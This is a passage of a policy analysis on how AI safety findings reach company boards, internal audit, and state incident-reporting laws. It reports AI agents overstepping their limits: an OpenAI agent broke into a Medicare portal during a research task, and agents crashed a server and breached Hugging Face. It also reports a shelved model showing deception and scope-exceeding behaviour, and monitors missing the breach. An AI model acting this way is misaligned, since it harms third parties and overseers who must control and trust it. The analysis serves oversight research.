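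The gap is wider for investigations. NOTUS reports that the Labor Department's new IG, former Republican congressman Anthony D'Esposito, dismissed his office's head of investigations almost immediately after taking over. That official had been leading an inquiry into alleged misconduct by the then Labor Secretary, who has since left. The office had not released a report by August and did not respond to NOTUS. The dismissal may have had causes unrelated to the inquiry. Either way, the rule on posting audits would not require the office to publish the inquiry's results.

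Some new leaders defend a closer relationship with management on principle. Brian Harrison, the acting IG at Housing and Urban Development, told a joint meeting of his staff and the department's that Congress had meant IGs to be the "strong right arm of the secretary". He argued that independence should reduce friction. Managers who trust an IG may indeed share records sooner and fix problems faster. But the 1978 Act separated auditors from the managers they audit because Congress expected their interests to conflict. Without evidence that agencies are fixing more problems, reduced friction could simply be the result of IGs criticizing them less.

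Inspector general offices still publish critical reports. The Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, complained to Secretary Linda McMahon about "unreasonable denials and delays" during a review of the department's staff cuts, and lost the post shortly afterwards. The final report still included a full section on the limits the department had placed on the review. Another report, in August 2026, disclosed that the department would not give the auditors an organisation chart.

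## How safety findings reach the board at AI companies

An inspector general's finished audit reaches the agency head, Congress and the public within days. A safety finding at an AI company usually goes to a manager, then to executives, and sometimes to the board. Only the board can overrule or replace the chief executive, so it matters who tells the directors about a problem and how soon.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

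At OpenAI, the documented way for safety findings to reach the board is through executives. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for new models. Top executives approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the executives can also decide without the group.

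The committee can demand reports from executives. OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee has become more independent since OpenAI set it up, when the directors leading it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own work (OpenAI, 2024). Its present chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the company.

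The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee, and the group notes that the public still lacks details of when and why it intervened.

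It is less clear how a finding reaches the committee. In September 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular reports and contact with the safety teams, and promised the full board periodic briefings. A tester who found a faulty filter ten days before a release might be able to mention it at one of these meetings, if one took place before the release. Otherwise she would depend on the Safety Advisory Group and the executives to pass it on.

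OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Under it, OpenAI must show the committee any material change to the framework and publish a log of changes within 30 days, but has no deadline for telling the committee about a dangerous test result or an incident. For details of who approves releases, the framework refers readers to the older one, which predates the restructuring.

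Events at OpenAI in summer 2026 show how a problem might not reach the board. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched the server and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

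A seven-day deadline starting on 27 June, like the one for agency heads, would have expired three days before the evaluations resumed. But the deadline would have helped only if someone had judged the activity serious enough to report, and the responders apparently judged that it wasn't.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working on a framework for this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.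 These reviews would be most useful to the board if the committee saw the same documents as the executives.

### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, findings also go to executives first. In version 2.2 (May 2025), a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The two executives make "the ultimate determination" and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

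The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its power over the company grows with time, according to Caputo's Lawfare article *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). Under version 2.2, Anthropic sent the Trust each release decision and the Safeguards Report supporting it before going ahead. This set a kind of deadline for informing the Trust, but it does little to help with problems that staff discover after release.

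The one route open to staff was to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to one or more directors. Stelling and colleagues rated this among the strongest commitments of its kind.

The route still covered only breaches of the policy, not disagreements about risk. Suppose a tester thought a filter was too weak, but the chief executive and the officer read her results, followed every step of the policy and approved the release. She would have had no breach to report.

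In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic published a long explanation of why it dropped them. The reporting routes may have changed too.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed bodies

Google DeepMind has published much less about which safety findings go to whom. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might review a finding, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered one of the framework's scores as a result.

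Outsiders can't tell from that wording whether any director hears about a dangerous result, whether safety staff may approach a director themselves, or how long anyone has to act. The company may have clear internal rules that it hasn't published, but its staff can't publicly hold managers to a rule that outsiders have never seen. DeepMind belongs to Google, so the highest board is that of Google's parent, Alphabet, which also oversees many other businesses.

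### Internal audit and its reporting line

Ordinary companies have an internal audit team, which is closer to an IG. It checks whether the company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. Its head is typically called the chief audit executive.

Most listed companies divide risk management according to the Three Lines Model. At a bank, for example, the staff who make loans are the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk specialists in the second line advise and challenge them. Internal auditors are the third line, and tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Most AI safety staff are in the second line at best, since they can challenge a product team but report to the same executives as that team.

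Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should adopt internal audit, an established practice, instead of inventing their own. He expected auditors to find safety practices that don't work and to give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. Whistleblowers could also go to them. He cited studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. He acknowledged that internal audit could add friction, that senior management could capture the auditors, and that it depends on individuals skilled enough to spot a bad practice.

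Internal auditors have the right to take findings to the board, which most safety staff lack, but they have no right to publish them. Unlike an inspector general, an auditor has no duty to inform a legislature or post the findings online if the directors read an alarming report and do nothing.

#### Four design choices

By December 2025 the discussion had moved on to practical details. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. They compared three levels of audit:

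| Level | What auditors check | How fast the results go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but people keep finding new ways around filters. The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for system audits. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. An auditor could have found this in the logs without being able to judge how dangerous the models were.

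Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. A fully outsourced team may be more independent, but giving outsiders deep access creates a security risk. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so the results of a yearly audit could be three releases old before the next one. They suggest more frequent checks for whatever changes fastest. Auditors' access could range from organisation charts to model logs and code, with protections such as time limits and secure rooms for the most sensitive material.

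#### What the European code requires

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning the severe, large-scale risks of the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit could do the assessment, but the code lets each company choose the assessor.

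A company with several boards has some choice about which one receives safety findings. At OpenAI, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. A report to them could satisfy the EU's code of practice even if nobody forwards it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter.

### Scores for the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise scored higher than language such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

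Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies differed most on governance:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 75% (Anthropic) |
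| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit". However, the researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

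A separate criterion covered reports to senior management and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75%, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%, and xAI and Cohere scored zero. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for giving its board the final decision but only 10% for reporting. The published evidence does not show that anyone at Naver has a clear duty to tell the board about the risks it decides on.

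These scores measure documents, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if it is careful, and good writing may earn a careless company a high score. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their standard as aspirational. They work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and G42 ranked third overall. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the ranking.

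Some scores are also out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. That framework would probably not raise OpenAI's zero for internal audit. It provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and a yearly assessment of the framework, but it doesn't create a team that audits safety work and reports to the board independently of management.

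### A dismissed chief executive and a shelved model

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left. Caputo writes that the new directors seemed less worried about catastrophic harm, and that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left by October 2024.

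The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce safety against a chief executive, though people often treat it as proof that a board can't. The directors complained that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, which made it hard to oversee the company. They did not publicly base the dismissal on any particular safety finding. They had the legal power to dismiss him and used it, but they could not make the decision last because nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned.

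OpenAI's board gave employees and investors only a vague phrase to explain why it had removed the chief executive. A more specific accusation might have served the board better. The EPA seven-day letter of 2019, for example, listed each refusal by date, so readers could judge the dispute for themselves.

In the second case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other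 whether it accurately reported what it had done.

This is good evidence that management at a frontier developer can act on its safety staff's findings, even at a commercial cost. OpenAI had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex within weeks. But the company was under unusual pressure, having disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier, and it might have decided differently in a quieter year.

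The case is weaker evidence about the board. Jain's reported reasons concern test results and don't show whether the Safety and Security Committee demanded the decision, approved it or was only told about it. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Had the executives decided to release the model anyway, the test results could have stopped it only if someone had taken them to the committee and it had intervened.

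### A safety team the chief executive cannot dismiss

Caputo argued that the events of 2023 showed an independent board is not enough if it gets its information from people the chief executive controls. When he wrote, OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and the group's members rotated every year. If testers found a danger and the group disagreed, it could recommend doing nothing.

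Caputo's remedy borrows from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can lose their jobs only for cause. The Reserve also funds itself with interest on the government securities it owns. Caputo would give similar protection to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Preparedness Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The board would have to ratify appointments, and members could not be removed at will. Their work would be funded with money set aside in advance, regardless of the company's growth. Both groups would report directly to the board. Other developers could copy the arrangement.

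This would clearly help the tester with the faulty filter. Her superiors could take the result to the directors without asking the executive who wanted to launch the model, and that executive could not fire them for it.

Such protection depends on enforcement, and the inspectors general who sued over their dismissal in 2025 did not get their jobs back. Caputo based his plan on the job protection at independent agencies, which the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling has also weakened. A private company can still promise its safety chief a fixed term, but if it broke the promise, a court would be more likely to award money than to restore the job.

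Caputo doesn't discuss one drawback of protection, which is that a safety chief who can't be fired for being too cautious may also be hard to fire for being slow or wrong. The IGs' own council, for example, has been very slow to investigate misconduct by its members.

#### Delay and friction

Caputo concedes that an independent unit would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards the benefits of AI. The objection carries some weight at a company that releases a major model every few months. If an insulated team demanded four more weeks of tests for each release, the extra tests would take up about a quarter of a 110-day cycle.

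However, the unit could tell the directors about a problem in an afternoon and let them decide whether it justified a delay, so it would not need a veto. Gomez and colleagues likewise found that audits of governance and systems interfere much less with releases than audits of models do. Friction is therefore a strong argument against giving safety staff control over launches but a fairly weak one against letting them speak to the board.

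#### Capture by management

Schuett warned that even auditors who formally report to the board can come to depend on executives. They work in the same building, need the executives' cooperation, and may want another job at the company later. Many employees of AI companies also own shares, so a delayed launch can cost them money. Caputo's separate fund would secure their salaries but not change the value of those shares.

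Directors can have divided loyalties too. Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only member of OpenAI's nonprofit board who did not also sit on the company's board, although the company had promised to have a second within a year of its restructuring. Two directors recently added to both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These facts make it harder to assume that the board will consider a safety report independently of the company's commercial interests, though they don't show that anyone has ignored a safety finding.

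#### Boards without enough technical knowledge

A director may receive an accurate report and fail to see why it matters. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, but all the members of his committee serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had given them dedicated staff. Members with other jobs can make only limited use of a 60-page evaluation that arrives two days before a meeting.

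This is the best practical argument for Caputo's plan, because an insulated safety unit could also serve as the committee's staff and explain which results were alarming and which were routine. But directors who can't check the unit's work would just depend on the safety chief instead of the chief executive. They would still need a second opinion from internal auditors or from outside evaluators with their own access to the board.

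None of this obliges the directors to act. Under Caputo's plan, a safety team could make sure the board knew about a faulty filter, but if the board approved the release anyway, the team could not take the finding any further. Caputo accepted that some external regulation would still be necessary.

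## State incident-reporting laws and the Medicare portal breach

A law can require a company to report incidents even if its executives and directors have decided to accept the risk. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report the most serious incidents to a state office. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws make the company responsible for reporting, and none gives safety staff a say in whether or how it reports. They also define a reportable incident so narrowly that OpenAI's breach of an Australian government health data portal in June 2026 probably falls outside all of them.

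### Who must report, to whom and how soon

The oldest of the three statutes is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The second is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The third is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

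All three laws apply to frontier developers, which they define as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The texts confirm the deadlines that people usually quote:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
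|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
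| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (annual audits from 2028) |

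In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are subject to it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine if they fail to do so.

The New York office that receives incident reports is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT has opened registration for large developers, which must sign up by 1 January. On 17 November, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

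A company can meet any of these duties with a very short report. The state forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The laws do not require the company to attach evidence, explain the cause or identify who raised the concern.

### When the deadline starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them three. When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. If engineers find an odd set of logs on Monday and the lawyers conclude three weeks later that the logs show an incident, the company can argue that it discovered the incident only then. IGs have similar leeway with the seven-day letter, because their duty begins when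 they become aware of a serious problem.

Illinois starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a conclusion. New York's rule joins both starting points with "or" and does not say which one governs when they differ. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, since listing both would otherwise serve no purpose, but a company that missed the earlier deadline would have reason to argue for the later one.

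The reporting deadlines do not start while the developer is unaware of an incident. The laws require large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, but do not specify how closely developers must monitor their models or how quickly they must check their logs.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

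- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

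"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

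Most of this list covers harm that has already happened. If a thief copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would have to report it under these laws only if somebody was hurt. Only the item on deception covers a warning sign, and it has several conditions. The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident that also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it doesn't widen the list.

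The company does not have to report the tester's finding about the faulty biological-weapons filter as an incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If the company is a large developer, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases the model. Her finding might appear there, but the company writes the summary and may redact it.

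One reasonable argument for a high threshold is that developers run huge numbers of tests, and a state office that received a notice about every failed filter would struggle to pick out the alarming ones. A law could still cover some near misses, for example by requiring reports of any theft of weights or any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computers.

### The company decides whether and how to report

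The reporting duty belongs to the "frontier developer", and none of the laws specifies who inside the company must perform it. A chief executive may give the decision to the head of safety, a lawyer or a committee. Safety staff have no right to approve the report, read it before it goes out or attach a dissent. If the staff who investigated an event think it qualifies and the company's lawyers disagree, the laws don't require the company to follow the staff's judgment.

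An inspector general (IG) is in a far stronger position than a company's AI safety team, because the IG writes the seven-day letter and the agency head must forward it to Congress unaltered. Under the state AI laws, the company both writes and submits the report, so it can settle an internal disagreement before the state learns of it.

Safety staff have some indirect ways to report separately, though the company still controls its own report. All three states must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and nothing in the texts excludes employees. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. California and Illinois also protect staff responsible for incident risks who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general. New York's final law does not, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute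 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included this protection.

A developer could change this through its safety framework, though none of the laws requires it to. Each law requires a large developer to publish a framework covering its internal governance and its response to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. If the framework said that the head of safety alone decided whether an event was reportable, a chief executive who overruled that decision would expose the company to a penalty. The company could later amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

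In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group could make that complaint because outsiders can compare a published promise with what the company has published, which suggests how such promises might be enforced. Outsiders have no similar way to notice a missing incident report.

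### What the public sees

The public can read the frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new models, but a company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

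Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction. When the Transportation Security Administration marked part of an IG's report as too sensitive to publish, the IG knew what the passage said and could complain to a Senate committee. A reader of a company's transparency report sees only the company's explanation of what it removed. The attorney general could sue over a document that failed to comply with the law, and the five-year rule should ensure that the original still exists when the case is brought.

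Incident reports are harder to obtain because developers file them in confidence and all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. California's legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive for the first weeks, when an attacker might exploit an unrepaired flaw. But the exemption has no end date, so it still covers a report about a flaw that the company fixed years ago.

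The states will instead publish or pass on summaries. Every year from 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports begin on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. All the reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

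A developer that discovers a critical safety incident on 2 January 2027 must report it to New York and Illinois by 5 January and to California by 17 January. The first annual summaries that could include the incident are due about a year later in California and New York, and almost two years later in Illinois. By contrast, an IG has three days to post a finished audit. The annual summaries may also contain little information, because only a few companies train models of this size and describing an incident in any detail would risk identifying the developer.

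California and Illinois allow the receiving office or the attorney general to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's law is worded more broadly and lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities". *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could help a state notice a pattern across companies, but it would not make the reports public.

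### Risks from models that only staff use

The laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and they define deployment as making the model available to a third party. A model that only the company's own staff use does not trigger this requirement, even if it is the company's most powerful. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers increasingly use such models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their research.

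SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. New York and Illinois have copied the requirement, but developers there can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal that accepts both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents.

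The summaries could give a state early notice of a danger, since they don't depend on anyone having been hurt. Their value depends on what the company assesses and how much of that it includes. The law does not say how long or detailed a summary must be, and the office has no express power to demand the assessment behind it. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public-records exemption also covers the summaries, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are.

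### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden describes it as the first state to do so. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It may insist on security measures, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises or forbidding notes.

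The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, describe any material departures, and assess internal controls in detail. The assessment of controls includes whether the company has given the senior people responsible for compliance enough power. This part of the audit could help safety staff, because an auditor might report that executives routinely overruled the person in charge of the framework.

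Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If the state's emergency agency or attorney general requests the report, the company may still apply the same redactions. Congress has stronger access rights to contract audits, since certain committee members can demand a complete copy from the agency head.

The Act also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident to the state on time. The audit covers compliance with section 10, on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in section 15. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own published procedure for identifying incidents, and might find an unreported one that way.

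### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and an agency called Services Australia runs it. In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a Medicare statistics portal. The best account of the dates comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a government minister tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

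| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
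| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the breach in a speech at the United Nations | 97 |
| 23 November | The minister tables the documents | 157 |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The time difference probably explains the date, since it was still 18 June in California.

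The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password.

#### What each side said

OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. It offered to brief the agency's security team and hand over evidence. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

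The Australian government said the OpenAI agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure, and three other government systems were potentially compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Kobie (2026) also describes officials' anger at the delay in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

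The two accounts of the damage are compatible, because program files and server settings can be non-public without containing anyone's medical history. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach is harder to explain. It took up to 54 days to find the breach, perhaps because it had to search billions of runs, although better monitoring might have caught the agent the same day. That search doesn't account for the 29 days or more between the security team's record and the email. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but it could have sent a brief warning first and the details later.

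The government was slow as well. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI contributed to the delay by writing about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff reading that inbox would expect strangers to point out flaws, and might not recognize the email as urgent news that an AI company's agent had already broken in. A reporting law can help by naming an office that must receive and review the report.

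### Would the state laws have required a report?

Only SB 53 was in force in June 2026, but the three definitions match so closely that one analysis serves for all of them. OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer. The internal model was very probably a frontier model, though the published accounts don't state how much computing power OpenAI used to train it. The breach can then be tested against each item in the definition:

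| Type of critical safety incident | What happened | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, causing death or injury | The agent entered a government server, and nobody took any weights | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised | The agent carried out something like a cyberattack, with minor direct effects | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody reported an injury | No |
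| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the breach, but no account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI | Probably not |

The wording of the second item makes it difficult to argue that a minor intrusion must be reported, because such an intrusion is not a catastrophic risk materialising. That risk is defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer who wanted a report might still argue that unsupervised hacking is one of the behaviours behind a catastrophic risk, and that any harm it causes is therefore enough.

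The fourth item is less certain because it depends on facts inside OpenAI. If the logs showed that the agent had disguised its traffic to avoid a monitor, the breach would come much closer to qualifying. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because the agent had been asked to research medical spending, not put through a test of deception. The state would still have to decide whether a break-in at a statistics portal demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It could reasonably decide that it did, since an agent that hacks a government to finish a research task might do more harm when given a more dangerous task. But the statute requires the deception itself to occur in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk, so a worrying break-in without deception is not enough.

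OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the breach to California. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face break-in that same summer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that omission a mistake.

#### The deadlines on the Medicare dates

If the breach had qualified, the delay would have been unlawful in California and would be even further outside the limits in the other two states. The calculation starts on 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI can have discovered it:

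| Law | Report due by | Days between that date and OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| New York, 72 hours (not yet in force) | 15 August | 26 |
| Illinois, 72 hours (not yet in force) | 15 August | 26 |

These dates could be earlier. The tabled documents show that the security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but an engineer may have seen the evidence days before. Under the Illinois wording, the 72 hours would begin once the company knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, even if nobody had written it up. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nothing suggests an imminent risk to anyone's life.

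A report filed on time might still not have reached Australia. SB 53 requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and none of the three laws requires them to tell the victim of an ordinary incident. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those to whom California's officials may forward a report. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government, but it does not have to. Services Australia needed to know first so that it could repair the portal, and these laws would have helped it only if a US official had chosen to pass on the information.

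### OpenAI's published incidents

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's misbehaving agents comes from disclosures that these state laws did not clearly require. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

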